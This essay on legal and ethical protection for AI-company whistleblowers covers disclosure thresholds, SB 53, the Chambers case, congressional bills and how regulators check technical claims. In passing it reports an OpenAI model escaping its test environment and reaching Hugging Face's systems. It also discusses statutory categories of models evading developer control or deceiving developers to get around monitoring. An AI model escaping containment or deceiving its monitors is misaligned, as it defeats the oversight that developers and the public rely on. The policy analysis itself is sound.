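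Davis's alternative rests on complicity, meaning a person's own part in a wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of it, an employee must speak if she believes that her organisation is doing something seriously wrong and that her work will contribute to it unless she reveals what she knows. Kenyon lists further conditions, including that the employee belongs to the organisation voluntarily and that her beliefs are justified and true. She does not have to expect to succeed.

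If a researcher has seen no misconduct, her duty to blow the whistle then depends on whether a lawful gamble can be a serious wrong. It plausibly can, since many people would call it wrong for a company to expose millions of people to a risk of death for profit without their consent, even if the disaster never comes. On this view, a researcher who makes models more capable has a stronger duty than one who works only on safeguards, although a safety tester also contributes to the wrong if the company uses her results to justify a reckless release. The requirement that the whistleblower's belief be true is hard to apply, because people may not learn until much later, if ever, whether the gamble was reckless.

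Under Davis's theory, she could also take the easier option of resigning, because her duty to speak lapses once she stops contributing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many people find this counterintuitive, because it implies that Edward Snowden, who had left his post when he exposed US surveillance, was not a whistleblower. Coxon's case is similar, because complicity better explains why he quit than why he told 100 million people about it.

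Ceva and Bocchiola (2019), in *Theories of whistleblowing*, sort views of whistleblowing into two families. One treats it as an extraordinary act of individual conscience, and the other as an ordinary duty that helps an organisation correct itself. They suggest using the two together, and the combination makes sense for AI. A tester who tells her managers that a safeguard is failing is doing her job, and she does not need the threat of a catastrophe to justify it. The size of the harm starts to matter when she considers breaking confidentiality.

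### The argument from stakes as a formula

A short calculation shows how a larger harm could make up for weaker evidence. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *H* the harm it would then do, and *r* the share of that harm that disclosure would avert. Let *C* be the cost of disclosing, which people bear whether or not the danger is real. It includes the speaker's lost career, the company's lost secrets and the public's loss if a useful product arrives late. The expected benefit of speaking is *p* × *r* × *H*. Disclosure pays when this is greater than *C*, or in other words when

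*p* > *C* / (*rH*).

Suppose disclosure costs $10 million and would avert 1% of the harm. If the harm is $1 billion, disclosure would avert $10 million of it, so the speaker breaks even only when she is certain. If the harm is $100 billion, the expected benefit exceeds the cost at any probability above 1%. The table gives the threshold for other values, with *r* still at 1%.

| Possible harm | Disclosure costs $100,000 | Disclosure costs $10 million | Disclosure costs $100 million |
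|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1% | 100% | never pays |
| $10 billion | 0.1% | 10% | 100% |
| $100 billion | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |
| $10 trillion | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

The value of *r* matters as much as that of *H*. A warning averts harm only if somebody believes it, that person acts, and the action works. If the chances of these are 50%, 20% and 10%, then *r* is 1%. If a regulator could easily stop a $1 billion fraud, so that *r* is 50%, the threshold falls from 100% to 2%, which is close to the threshold for the $100 billion catastrophe. A lawmaker could therefore do as much good by giving AI researchers somewhere effective to report as by excusing them for speaking on weaker evidence.

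The formula does not mention AI, so a virologist or a dam engineer with the same four numbers would have the same reason to speak. The argument supports more protection for warnings about very large harms in any industry. It supports more protection for AI workers in particular only if they come across such harms more often than other people do.

### Disputed estimates and tiny probabilities

The obvious weakness is that nobody knows the numbers. Hubinger personally put the risk of human extinction within a decade at above 10%, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026), while the anonymous member of Congress thought Coxon was wrong. If the harm is $100 billion and the other figures stay the same, a researcher who puts the probability at 10% should speak, but one who puts it at 0.1% should not. Researchers can disagree just as widely about *r*.

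It also matters whether an estimate of the probability of disaster covers the whole industry or a single model. The same newsletter reports that Hubinger judged current models to be low-risk. Someone can believe the industry is heading for disaster and still think the model her company is about to release is fairly safe. Her high estimate is then a reason to argue for regulation, but a poor reason to leak details of that release.

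A more fundamental objection is that a big enough harm can justify almost anything. If each of eight billion lives is worth $10 million, human extinction would cost $80 quadrillion. With *C* at $10 million and *r* at 1%, disclosure would be justified once the probability reached about one in 80 million. No one can estimate a probability that small or rule it out, so the formula would favor disclosure by every anxious employee.

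One reply is to require a minimum of evidence however great the harm. That minimum could be De George's documented evidence or the weaker legal test of reasonable belief, which asks whether a person with similar knowledge in the same position could reasonably believe the same thing. Which standard a statute should set is a separate question. Another reply is that people who worry about AI aren't relying on tiny probabilities, since 10% is about the chance of getting heads three times in a row. This reply helps people who have good grounds for a figure like that, but not someone whose only argument is that the probability isn't zero.

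Disclosure can also cause harm on the same scale, which people who appeal to the size of the harm seldom count. A warning might contain technical details that help an attacker, or it might slow down a careful company and let a reckless one take the lead. If disclosure has a chance *s* of causing such harm, the expected gain from speaking becomes (*pr* − *s*)*H* − *C*. When *s* is larger than *pr*, speaking does more harm than good, and a larger *H* makes it worse. If *p* and *r* are both 1%, a one-in-10,000 chance that disclosure leads to catastrophe cancels the benefit.

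### False alarms

If people speak whenever the probability is above 1%, most of their warnings will be false alarms, and listeners may pay less attention to the next one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody will later need to give a true warning about an equally large danger, and that an earlier false alarm would reduce the share of harm this warning averts from 1% to 0.9%. The expected loss from a false alarm is then 10% of 0.1% of *H*. For a $100 billion harm, that is $10 million, which equals the original cost of disclosure and raises the threshold from 1% to about 2%.

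This loss grows with *H*, unlike the speaker's lost salary, so in the example the threshold never falls below about 1%, however large the possible harm. False alarms are therefore a strong objection to the claim that a large enough catastrophe justifies speaking on any evidence, but a weaker objection to speaking when someone has good reason to put the danger at 10%.

The response to Coxon suggests that a warning can lose credibility before anyone knows whether it is false. The anonymous member of Congress discounted predictions because they were extreme, so claiming a larger *H* can reduce *r*. But dozens of other members reacted with alarm, so the effect on Congress as a whole may have been the opposite. It is too early to say whether members will pay more or less attention to the next researcher who resigns.

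A speaker can limit the damage by stating how confident she is. If she gives a 5% chance of disaster and none happens, she has not been proved wrong, although many people will think she has. She will be even more useful if she says what she saw, because listeners can then judge the evidence themselves.

### The unilateralist's curse

So far the calculation has concerned one person, but a frontier company has many insiders who might each disclose the same thing. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the problem this creates in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). When any one of several well-meaning people can act alone, and each makes some error in estimating whether the action would do good, the person who most overestimates the benefits decides for everyone.

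Suppose that 50 insiders know something that it would be a mistake to disclose, and that each has an independent 5% chance of disclosing it. The chance that all 50 keep quiet is 0.95^50, or about 8%. So the chance that at least one of them discloses it is about 92%, even though any given insider would very probably make the right decision.

The curse also affects how much an outsider can learn from a warning. Suppose each insider would disclose a real danger with a probability of 20% and an imaginary one with a probability of 5%. A warning from one randomly chosen insider would be decent evidence, since it is four times as likely if the danger is real. But with 50 insiders, at least one warning is almost certain if the danger is real and 92% likely if it is imaginary, so the public learns very little from hearing that someone has spoken. The public can learn much more from the number of insiders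 who speak, since about ten would if the danger were real and two or three if it were not.

Other Anthropic staff agreed with Coxon's warning. Their agreement is good evidence that he described their beliefs correctly, but weaker evidence that those beliefs are true, because they replied after he had posted and shared a workplace and much of the same evidence with him.

The 92% figure depends heavily on the insiders' errors being independent. If all 50 would make the same mistake, the probability of a wrongful disclosure falls back to 5%. Real insiders are somewhere between these two cases. They may also share a bias towards silence, because their equity gains value when the company does well. In that case, the greater danger is that nobody reports something that should be reported.

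The unilateralist's curse applies to AI companies as well as to whistleblowers. If five developers each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous model is safe to release, the chance that at least one releases it is about 23%. Critics who cite the curse against whistleblowers should worry about this risk too, and an insider's warning may be the only check on the most optimistic developer.

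Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position should talk to one another, ask themselves why nobody else has acted, and give weight to the group's judgement. A researcher can do some of this by raising her concern internally, as De George recommends. She may learn that colleagues considered the danger months ago and had a good answer. But confidentiality rules may stop her from consulting anyone outside the company, and everyone she can consult may own shares in it.

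### How confidential disclosure changes the calculation

Many of these objections are weaker when the researcher reports in confidence to a body that can assess what she says. Most of the company's secrets stay protected, and a mistaken report need not frighten the public or discredit the next person who speaks. If *C* falls from $10 million to $100,000, the threshold for a $1 billion harm drops from 100% to 1%, as the table shows. The curse is also weaker, because the researcher no longer decides alone whether the public learns of the danger. A body that received several reports could also compare them to see whether they rested on separate observations.

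The drawback of confidentiality is that the recipient may ignore the report or lack the power to act on it. If *r* falls a hundredfold along with *C*, the speaker gains nothing. The recipient also has to spend time on weak reports and needs a way to screen them.

Coxon would have achieved little by giving his warning in confidence. An official who learned privately that AI researchers fear extinction would have had no model to inspect and no release to delay. Coxon was trying to change what voters and legislators thought, and he could do that without revealing a secret. The tester with the biological weapons results, however, has evidence that an official could act on at once, and publishing it might help the people she is worried about. The argument from stakes gives her a good reason to report in confidence well before she is certain, but a much weaker reason to publish.

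## Setting the threshold when no law has been broken

The tester with the biological weapons results has a good reason to report them in confidence, but a good reason does not protect her job. For that, her report has to fit the words of a statute. Lawmakers have used three thresholds for what an employee may report:

- a violation of law, as in California's section 1102.5;
- a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, as in the federal Whistleblower Protection Act, the Illinois statute and the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act;
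- a catastrophic risk, as in California's SB 53.

### Why a grave danger can be lawful

The best legal argument for treating AI separately is that companies build models faster than legislatures write rules. Aviation regulators have had decades to write rules in response to accidents, so an airline mechanic who finds a cracked part can usually name a rule that somebody has broken. An AI tester who discovers a new dangerous ability often has no such rule to name, because no legislator foresaw the ability.

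During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) imagine an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body. They think it is unclear whether any law would have protected her. Most state laws protect only reports of violations, and it is hard to say which law a company breaks by running a test that might go wrong.

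Congress is unlikely to write the missing rules soon. In mid-September 2026, a "kill switch" bill, a ban on superintelligence and a safety bill were before the Senate or about to be introduced, but none had a timetable for a vote, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

The gap is smaller in California than it was in 2024, partly because SB 53 imposes duties on frontier developers that are separate from its whistleblower provisions. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It also prohibits frontier developers of any size from making materially false statements about those risks. Section 1102.5 protects employees who report a breach of any statute, so it now covers reports that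 a developer has breached these duties. Suppose a company's framework promises that it will not release a model that gives expert help with biological weapons unless certain safeguards work. If the safeguards fail and the company releases the model anyway, the tester can report a violation of law, as can an engineer on another team who reads her results.

The weakness is that the company writes the framework. SB 53 lists the subjects the framework must address but sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be, and a company can weaken its promises if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) gives the example of xAI, which complies with a barebones framework written in general terms. A company that makes few promises has fewer it can break, so employees at the least careful companies may have the least protection.

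### What the danger statutes require

The federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects government employees who disclose what they reasonably believe is evidence of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The Illinois statute has a similar test but requires a "good faith belief", which depends more on the employee's honesty and less on the quality of her evidence.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would apply the same phrase to private-sector reports of dangers from AI, and would expand it to cover dangers to national security. It would also protect reports of an "AI security vulnerability", a security lapse that could let somebody steal a state-of-the-art system. An employee reporting such a lapse would not have to show that the theft would endanger anyone.

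SB 53 is much narrower. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, and that this danger results from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this through one of three routes:

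- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful federal activity, harm to which the model did not materially contribute, and risks from information that is already public in a substantially similar form.

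SB 53 combines something close to the federal danger standard with a second, harder test, which is that the risk must be catastrophic. A cyberattack that destroys $1 billion of property and injures nobody fits the definition of a catastrophic risk, but an employee who warns of it may still be unprotected because she has not described a danger to public health or safety.

Few employees can use even this narrow protection. SB 53 covers only those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", which include harm from a catastrophic risk and fatal losses of control. A safety tester qualifies, but a contractor probably does not, nor does an engineer who trains models and comes across the same results by chance. LawAI had praised an earlier draft for covering contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower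 Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The narrower group can be defended because safety staff are the most likely to understand what they have found, but it also lets a company limit how many people the law protects, since the company decides who has safety responsibilities.

### How courts read "substantial and specific"

Courts have interpreted the federal phrase for decades. The most useful decision for AI is *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit.

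Teresa Chambers was Chief of the United States Park Police, which patrols federal parks and roads around Washington. In late 2003 she told a *Washington Post* reporter and a congressional staffer that her force had too few officers to keep the public safe. The Interior Department put her on leave three days after the article appeared and fired her the following July. The board that hears federal employees' appeals upheld the firing, holding that her warnings were unprotected because staffing was a question of policy on which reasonable people could differ.

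The Federal Circuit rejected that reasoning in 2008. A warning about public safety can be protected even if it is also one side of a policy dispute. When the case returned in 2010, the court considered how likely the harm is, how soon it may occur, and how bad it would be. Likelihood and timing help show whether a danger is specific, and severity shows whether it is substantial. The court found that successful whistleblowers in earlier cases had pointed either to harm that had already happened or to detailed circumstances that made harm likely soon. It repeated an older rule against protecting warnings of a "negligible, remote, or ill-defined peril".

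Chambers had said that traffic accidents were increasing on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, where two officers were often on patrol instead of the recommended four. The court held that the law protected this statement because she had named a harm, its cause and evidence that it was already happening, and her expertise made her belief reasonable. The court held that the law did not protect her disclosure that she had requested $8 million more for the next year, although she argued that lack of money was the root of the problem. It did not decide whether the law protected her general complaint that there were too few officers to protect the city's green spaces, on which the two members of the appeals board had disagreed.

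The decision is encouraging for AI workers in some ways. It concerned traffic accidents, which are far short of a catastrophe, and a dispute over whether to release a model resembles the policy disputes that the court did not treat as disqualifying. Employees may also warn of a danger before anyone is hurt. The court cited a 1992 case about a designer of body armour who complained that real mines were much more powerful than the ones the army had told him to design for. A tester who finds that a safeguard stops only weaker attacks than real criminals use is in almost the same position. In another case the court cited, an employee objected to a plan to make people without the right experience responsible for transporting nuclear weapons safely. The court had let that case proceed because the employee described the risks in detail. That reasoning may help someone who objects when a company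 dismantles its safety team.

The Federal Circuit's decision is less helpful to people who fear unlikely catastrophes. In the previous section's example, disclosing a possible $100 billion harm was worthwhile at any probability above 1%. But the court wrote that a danger should not qualify if it could cause harm only under "speculative or improbable conditions", and a judge could easily call a 2% chance improbable. Since the danger must be specific as well as substantial, a huge harm may not make up for a low probability. The Senate bill is slightly looser, because it refers to a danger that AI "may pose". Legislators who want to protect warnings about unlikely disasters would do better to tell courts explicitly to weigh likelihood against severity.

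*Chambers* interprets a law for federal employees, so judges applying the Illinois statute or a new AI law would not have to follow it. They would probably consult it anyway, because the key words are the same.

### Four disclosures

The table applies the three thresholds to four warnings. Each comes from a safety tester who works in California for a large frontier developer and reports to a government body the relevant law allows her to tell. The answers are predictions of how a court would rule. Those in the middle column apply if a statute with the federal wording covers her.

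| What the tester reports | Violation of law | Substantial and specific danger | SB 53's catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A released model gives expert help in making biological weapons | Only if the release broke a law, such as the duty to follow the company's framework | Probably protected | Probably protected |
| A released model gives expert help with conventional explosives | Probably unprotected | Probably protected | Unprotected |
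| A model is likely to escape its test environment | Only if the company broke a promise in its framework or another rule | Depends on what the model could reach and do | Only if the escape could foreseeably cause mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, and endanger the public |
| AI companies may lose control of their systems within years | Unprotected | Almost certainly unprotected | Almost certainly unprotected |

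The biological weapons case is strong under *Chambers* because the model is already in use, the possible harm is severe and the tester has results to show. Under SB 53, the company's best argument would be that everything the model tells people is already in textbooks. The tester could answer that the model can also diagnose why a particular experiment failed and suggest a remedy, which a textbook cannot do. It is still unsettled how similar public information must be for the exclusion to apply.

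LawAI devised the explosives case to show how narrow SB 53 is. A truck bomb can kill more than 50 people, but explosives are not among the listed weapons, and a model is not acting without oversight when a person asks it for instructions and follows them. In LawAI's version, the company also lies about its test results. Even that might not violate SB 53, because its ban on false statements covers catastrophic risk and the company's compliance with its framework. If it doesn't, the tester would have to find another law that the lie broke.

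A list of routes lets companies and employees know what the law covers, but it works only if legislators foresee the dangers. They often cannot, and the case for a special AI law began with that fact. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update three of SB 53's definitions, including that of a frontier model but not that of catastrophic risk.

The likely escape resembles the Hugging Face incident. SB 53 lists evasion of control as a route to catastrophic harm, but an employee who warned of the escape in advance would also have needed grounds to foresee mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. The danger standard would suit her better if she could say which weakness the model might exploit, what it could reach and when the test would start. She would still have difficulty showing that a break-in at another company threatens public health or safety.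 The Senate bill's reference to national security could help her if the model was capable of serious cyberattacks.

A general fear of losing control of AI meets two parts of SB 53's definition, because human extinction would exceed 50 deaths and the definition lists evasion of control as one way the harm could occur. It still fails the definition because the danger is not specific. *Chambers* leads to the same answer. This is less harsh than it looks, because a person can voice a general fear without revealing anything confidential.

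Someone with the same fear may also have evidence of a particular problem. Under SB 53, critical safety incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The company must report such an incident to the state within 15 days. If it does not, an employee can report a clear violation of the law without having to argue about the future of AI.

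### Objections to the danger standard

Companies can fairly complain that "substantial and specific" is vague. Sayidali and colleagues reply that federal law has used the phrase for decades, but the precedents discussed in *Chambers* concern things like missile residue, sandblasting and road accidents, so they offer limited guidance on a model that might help a stranger attack a power grid. Vagueness also hurts employees, who may keep quiet if they can't tell whether the law protects them.

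SB 53's numbers only partly solve the problem. A tester cannot know whether an attack would injure 40 people or 60, so she cannot tell which side of the figure of 50 it would fall on. A better approach would be to keep the danger standard and add SB 53's three routes as examples, stating that other dangers may qualify. Employees with the clearest cases would then know that the law covered them, and the tester with the explosives results would not lose protection just because nobody had anticipated her case.

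Experts disagree widely about the probability of an AI disaster, but a court would not have to decide who is right. Under the test quoted in *Chambers*, a belief is reasonable if a disinterested observer who knew what the employee knew could reach the same conclusion, even if most would not. This test is much easier to satisfy than De George's condition for a duty to speak, which requires evidence that would convince an impartial observer.

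That test is so lenient that almost any pessimistic belief about AI might pass. When respected researchers put the risk of extinction above 10%, a court could hardly call an employee unreasonable for being equally worried. Courts would have to rely almost entirely on the requirement of a specific danger to screen claims, which is a good reason to keep the word "specific" even in a law that relaxes the likelihood requirement.

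Companies also worry that employees will use safety complaints to gain leverage in ordinary employment disputes. Every model has flaws, so a researcher who expects a bad review can find one to write a memo about. If the company later dismisses her, she can call it retaliation. Under both SB 53 and the federal Whistleblower Protection Act, once she shows that a protected disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This standard is hard to meet, especially for a young company with poor personnel records.

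Employers can misuse old grievances too. Two of the charges against Chambers concerned incidents between March and September 2003, and the department did nothing about them until she had spoken to the press and Congress. Sayidali and colleagues recount that OpenAI fired a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a colleague, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell from these facts who is right.

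A catastrophic threshold would reduce opportunistic claims, but largely by excluding people, including honest ones. The OpenAI executive's concerns about children might have qualified as a danger to public health, but they were unlikely to meet SB 53's definition. Requiring details would screen out opportunistic claims more precisely. An employee who invents a danger to save her job would have to name a model, a test or a safeguard, and the company could then check the claim. To learn how often people abuse the broad standard, legislators could examine cases from Illinois and New York, where it already applies to ordinary employers.

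### "Failure to appropriately respond"

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act protects reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger, but not every warning of such a danger. Its supporters often overlook this drafting problem.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis from AIWI and another research group, call this language unprecedented in federal whistleblowing law. They argue that it doubles the whistleblower's burden, since she must establish both the danger and that the company's response was inadequate. It would also give the employer a defence, because the company could call any response appropriate, even a cosmetic one. They recommend deleting the language.

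The first criticism is somewhat overstated. The bill protects an employee who "reasonably believes" the conduct is a violation, so she would not have to prove that the response was inadequate. She would still need reasonable grounds to think so, and lawyers would argue over the phrase for years.

A more basic problem is timing. If a tester tells her manager about a danger as soon as she discovers it, the company has not yet had a chance to respond, so it is hard to say that it has failed to. The bill is meant to protect internal reports, but read literally, it might not protect this first one unless the danger also involved a breach of federal law or a security vulnerability. An employee would then be safer waiting until her company had failed to act before reporting a danger, when the law should encourage her to report it early.

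The phrase may be meant to stop employees from going to the government about problems their company is already fixing. Lawmakers could do this more directly with a rule about when an employee may report externally. Deleting the phrase would leave the familiar danger standard and protect the tester at lunch on Monday.

Gitau and colleagues also object that the bill covers only violations of federal law, and they would add state AI laws. The main legal duties specific to frontier developers come from the states, so an employee who told a federal agency that her company had broken SB 53 could not rely on this part of the bill.

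### A threshold based on what disclosure would achieve

A more ambitious proposal would protect anyone who reasonably believes that her disclosure will lower the chance of a catastrophe. Like the formula in the previous section, this test depends on whether speaking would help rather than on how dangerous the model is. It could protect a warning that would fail under *Chambers* because the disaster was unlikely. It could also cover facts that are not dangers in themselves, such as the fact that a company's board never saw the results of a safety test. It would not protect someone who published a dangerous recipe to prove that a model could produce it, unless she could reasonably believe that publishing it would make a catastrophe less likely.

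Courts would find the rule hard to apply because a judge would have to ask what a regulator might have done with the information and whether that would have worked. The rule would also favour employees who expect the government to act. An employee with solid evidence might lose protection because she admitted she expected to be ignored, while a colleague with weaker evidence and more faith in officials kept hers.

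The larger problem is that this threshold would allow too much. Experts disagree about what makes AI safer, so an employee could reasonably believe that many disclosures would help. An engineer might take one company's safety techniques to a competitor, sincerely believing that both should use them. LawAI warns that an overly broad law would let companies obtain each other's secrets by hiring the right people, and this threshold would give those people a defence.

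The proposal is more workable for confidential reports to a government office, where a mistaken report does less damage. Even then, the law should require the employee to identify a fact she learned at work. Otherwise courts would have to judge her opinions about the future of AI, which they are poorly equipped to do.

### The bills in Congress

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has made little progress as a separate bill. On 15 May 2025, Senator Grassley introduced S. 1792 and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced its companion, H.R. 3460. The Senate version went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, and wtfvote.us' tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, listed no later action as of June 2026. The House version went to the Committee on Education and the Workforce, and congress.wiki's tracking page of the same title showed no further progress six months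 later.

The defence bill offers a better chance because Congress treats it as must-pass legislation. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to it, SA 6115. The Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18–9 on 12 June to send the bill to the full Senate, MeriTalk reported. The amendment was still a proposal when Sayidali and colleagues wrote about it on 20 August. To become law, it has to get into the Senate's bill and then survive negotiations with the House.

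By contrast, the whistleblower section of the Great American AI Act protected only people who reported violations of federal law, according to Bullock. Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released the act as a discussion draft in June, with federal rules for frontier developers and a three-year override of some state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) led with the override. Bullock thought the whistleblower section added little, since California and other states already protect reports of federal violations. Trahan's office signalled that it might be willing to strengthen the section.

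Instead, the two representatives dropped the section when they introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act in July. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026), a commentary from the Canary Institute, points out that the new bill contains no whistleblower protection. The commentary had described the whistleblower title as the draft's best-thought-out provision because it covered the whole industry and employees could not sign their rights away. Bullock's criticism was about what those employees could report, so both judgements can be right. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

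New York's RAISE Act is already law and requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. Bullock describes these provisions as substantially identical to SB 53's. Illinois has enacted a similar law that adds independent audits. For whistleblowers, the main effect of both laws is that more bad behaviour becomes illegal. This matters less than in California, because general whistleblower statutes in New York and Illinois already protect people who warn of danger.

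### What happens if Congress overrides state AI laws

Federal law can override state law. The Great American AI Act would have suspended state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that this could displace all three state laws on frontier developers. Bullock thinks the draft would also have applied to many other state laws, because he expects courts to consider what a law does more than its label. The Supreme Court did this when it struck down a California ban on selling certain pig meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses. The narrower FRONTIER Act would override state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and its sponsors name the California, New York and Illinois laws among those affected.

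Either bill could reduce whistleblowers' protection without mentioning them. Section 1102.5 protects an employee who reports that her company has broken its published safety framework, because SB 53 makes that a violation. If Congress overrides the duty to follow the framework, ignoring it will no longer violate SB 53, and an employee who makes the same report will have no state violation to point to.

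A federal replacement would restore some of this. The FRONTIER Act would create its own duties to publish frameworks and report incidents, and section 1102.5 also covers violations of federal law. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no avenue to report violations of it. That is true of the bill itself, but a California employee who reported her company to the government for breaking the new federal rules would still have the state's general protection. An employee in a state with a weaker law might have no such protection.

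Protection could still shrink in California, because some state duties have no federal equivalent. Bullock says the Great American AI Act would almost certainly have displaced a California law that makes developers publish information about their training data, so employees would have had no breach of that law to report. States would also be unable to pass some new laws while the override lasted, and employees would miss out on the protection linked to those laws. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* identifies a further risk in the FRONTIER Act. The override doesn't depend on the new federal duties, so if a court struck down the duties, the state laws could stay displaced with nothing in their place.

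Protection for warnings of danger is more likely to survive federal preemption, because it doesn't depend on any rule about how companies build models. SB 53 stops applying only "to the extent" that federal law preempts it, so a court could suspend its transparency rules and keep its protection for employees who report dangers from catastrophic risks. A company might argue, however, that the whole statute regulates AI development. The Illinois and New York whistleblower statutes should be even less vulnerable to preemption, because they apply to all industries.

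Congress would therefore have more reason to protect warnings of danger if it overrode state AI laws than if it left them alone. Obernolte is the House sponsor of both the FRONTIER Act and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, so he and Trahan could copy the danger standard from the second bill into the first, preferably without the words about an appropriate response.

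## Checking technical claims

Even if a statute protects a tester who reports that her company's model helps people make biological weapons, someone still has to find out whether she is right. An investigator who suspects a false invoice can ask the supplier. The tester's evidence, however, consists of results from a model that may not be public, and most people who understand those results work for the company she is accusing.

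### What insiders can see

Staff at a frontier company can see models before release, copies saved partway through training, unpublished tests, and colleagues' arguments about what the results mean. A regulator or journalist usually has only the published safety report, perhaps redacted, and the released model. Outsiders can test that model, but by then some of the danger may have passed or already caused harm. Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on company procedures that nobody can learn about by questioning the model, such as whether monitoring covers every use of it.

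Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, trace this information gap to five causes: AI abilities are growing quickly, models are relatively cheap to steal, their inner workings are opaque, government agencies have few qualified technical staff, and Washington and Silicon Valley distrust each other. Governments could ease the staff shortage by hiring, but they can do much less about the opacity, which is a problem for the companies' own researchers too. Ganz and Koch conclude that employees are much better placed to detect risks than a regulator would be. They cite *Silicon Sentinels* (Green-Lowe, Fehrenbach and Reddish, 2025), a law review article that treats whistleblower protection as a way to manage the gap.

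The gap between insiders and outsiders makes insiders more valuable, but it also makes their mistakes harder to catch, because outsiders who cannot check a warning cannot refute it if it is false. Insiders often know only part of what is happening. Wilson and colleagues describe how ten more Boeing employees went public after the death of Joshua Dean, who had raised concerns about the company's aircraft. Each had seen safety hazards, but they did not know about one another, so none of them could give a full account of what was wrong. An AI tester with an equally narrow view might underestimate a danger or raise an alarm about a safeguard that another team has already fixed.

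### Reactors, drugs and banks

Outsiders struggle to check technical claims in other industries too. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) notes that independent reviewers already check whether companies follow their rules in finance, cybersecurity, nuclear power, oil and gas, and aviation. Secrecy and technical difficulty are normal in these industries, and regulators have found ways to deal with them.

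Nuclear regulators station inspectors at power plants. Engineers estimate how likely a reactor's core is to suffer damage in a given year, and US regulators use one in 10,000 as a benchmark. People argue about the estimates but agree on what they are estimating. Before a trial, a drug company has to tell the regulator which outcome it will measure, so reviewers can notice if the final report features a more favorable one. US law does not make AI companies list their safety tests in advance, so an outsider who reads a safety report may not know that a result is missing.

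There is also no agreed way to measure the risk from AI. If a model answers 70% of a set of difficult virology questions, two experts can accept the score and still disagree about how much more likely a biological attack has become. The closest comparison is finance before the 2008 crisis, when banks, rating agencies and regulators had plenty of data on mortgage securities and most of them still misjudged the risk.

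So AI differs from these industries mainly in degree, and the difference may shrink as standards develop. The difference is also much larger for forecasts than for facts. An investigator with access can establish whether a company ran a test, what the score was and who saw it, but nobody can look up the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Handling an AI disclosure well therefore depends largely on identifying the claims that an investigator can check.

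### Handling a report step by step

Imagine a tester tells a government office that her company left a dangerous result out of its safety report. She says that in April the model completed 14 of 20 tasks involved in making a biological weapon while its safeguards were switched off. The report, published in June, gives the highest score as 6 out of 20 and concludes that the model offers little help. She believes managers dropped the April result to protect the launch date, and she expects somebody to use the model in an attack within a year.

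The office should separate what the whistleblower observed from what she infers. She saw the score of 14, and anyone can read the score of 6, but she is inferring the managers' motive and forecasting the attack. The office can check both scores without judging the motive or the forecast. It should not reject the whole report because the forecast sounds extreme, or accept the forecast because the scores are accurate.

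The company could have an innocent reason for leaving the result out, so the office needs to work out which records or tests would show whether it does.

| Possible explanation | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| The April test used an earlier version of the model | Version numbers in the test log, and a repeat of the test on the released model |
| A scoring error inflated the April result | The model's original answers, marked again by someone who has not seen the first marks |
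| The company gave the result to officials but kept it out of the public report | The unredacted report |
| Managers knew the result was valid and removed it | Drafts of the report and messages among the people who edited it |

Repeating the test would be especially useful because it does not depend on anyone's honesty or memory. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

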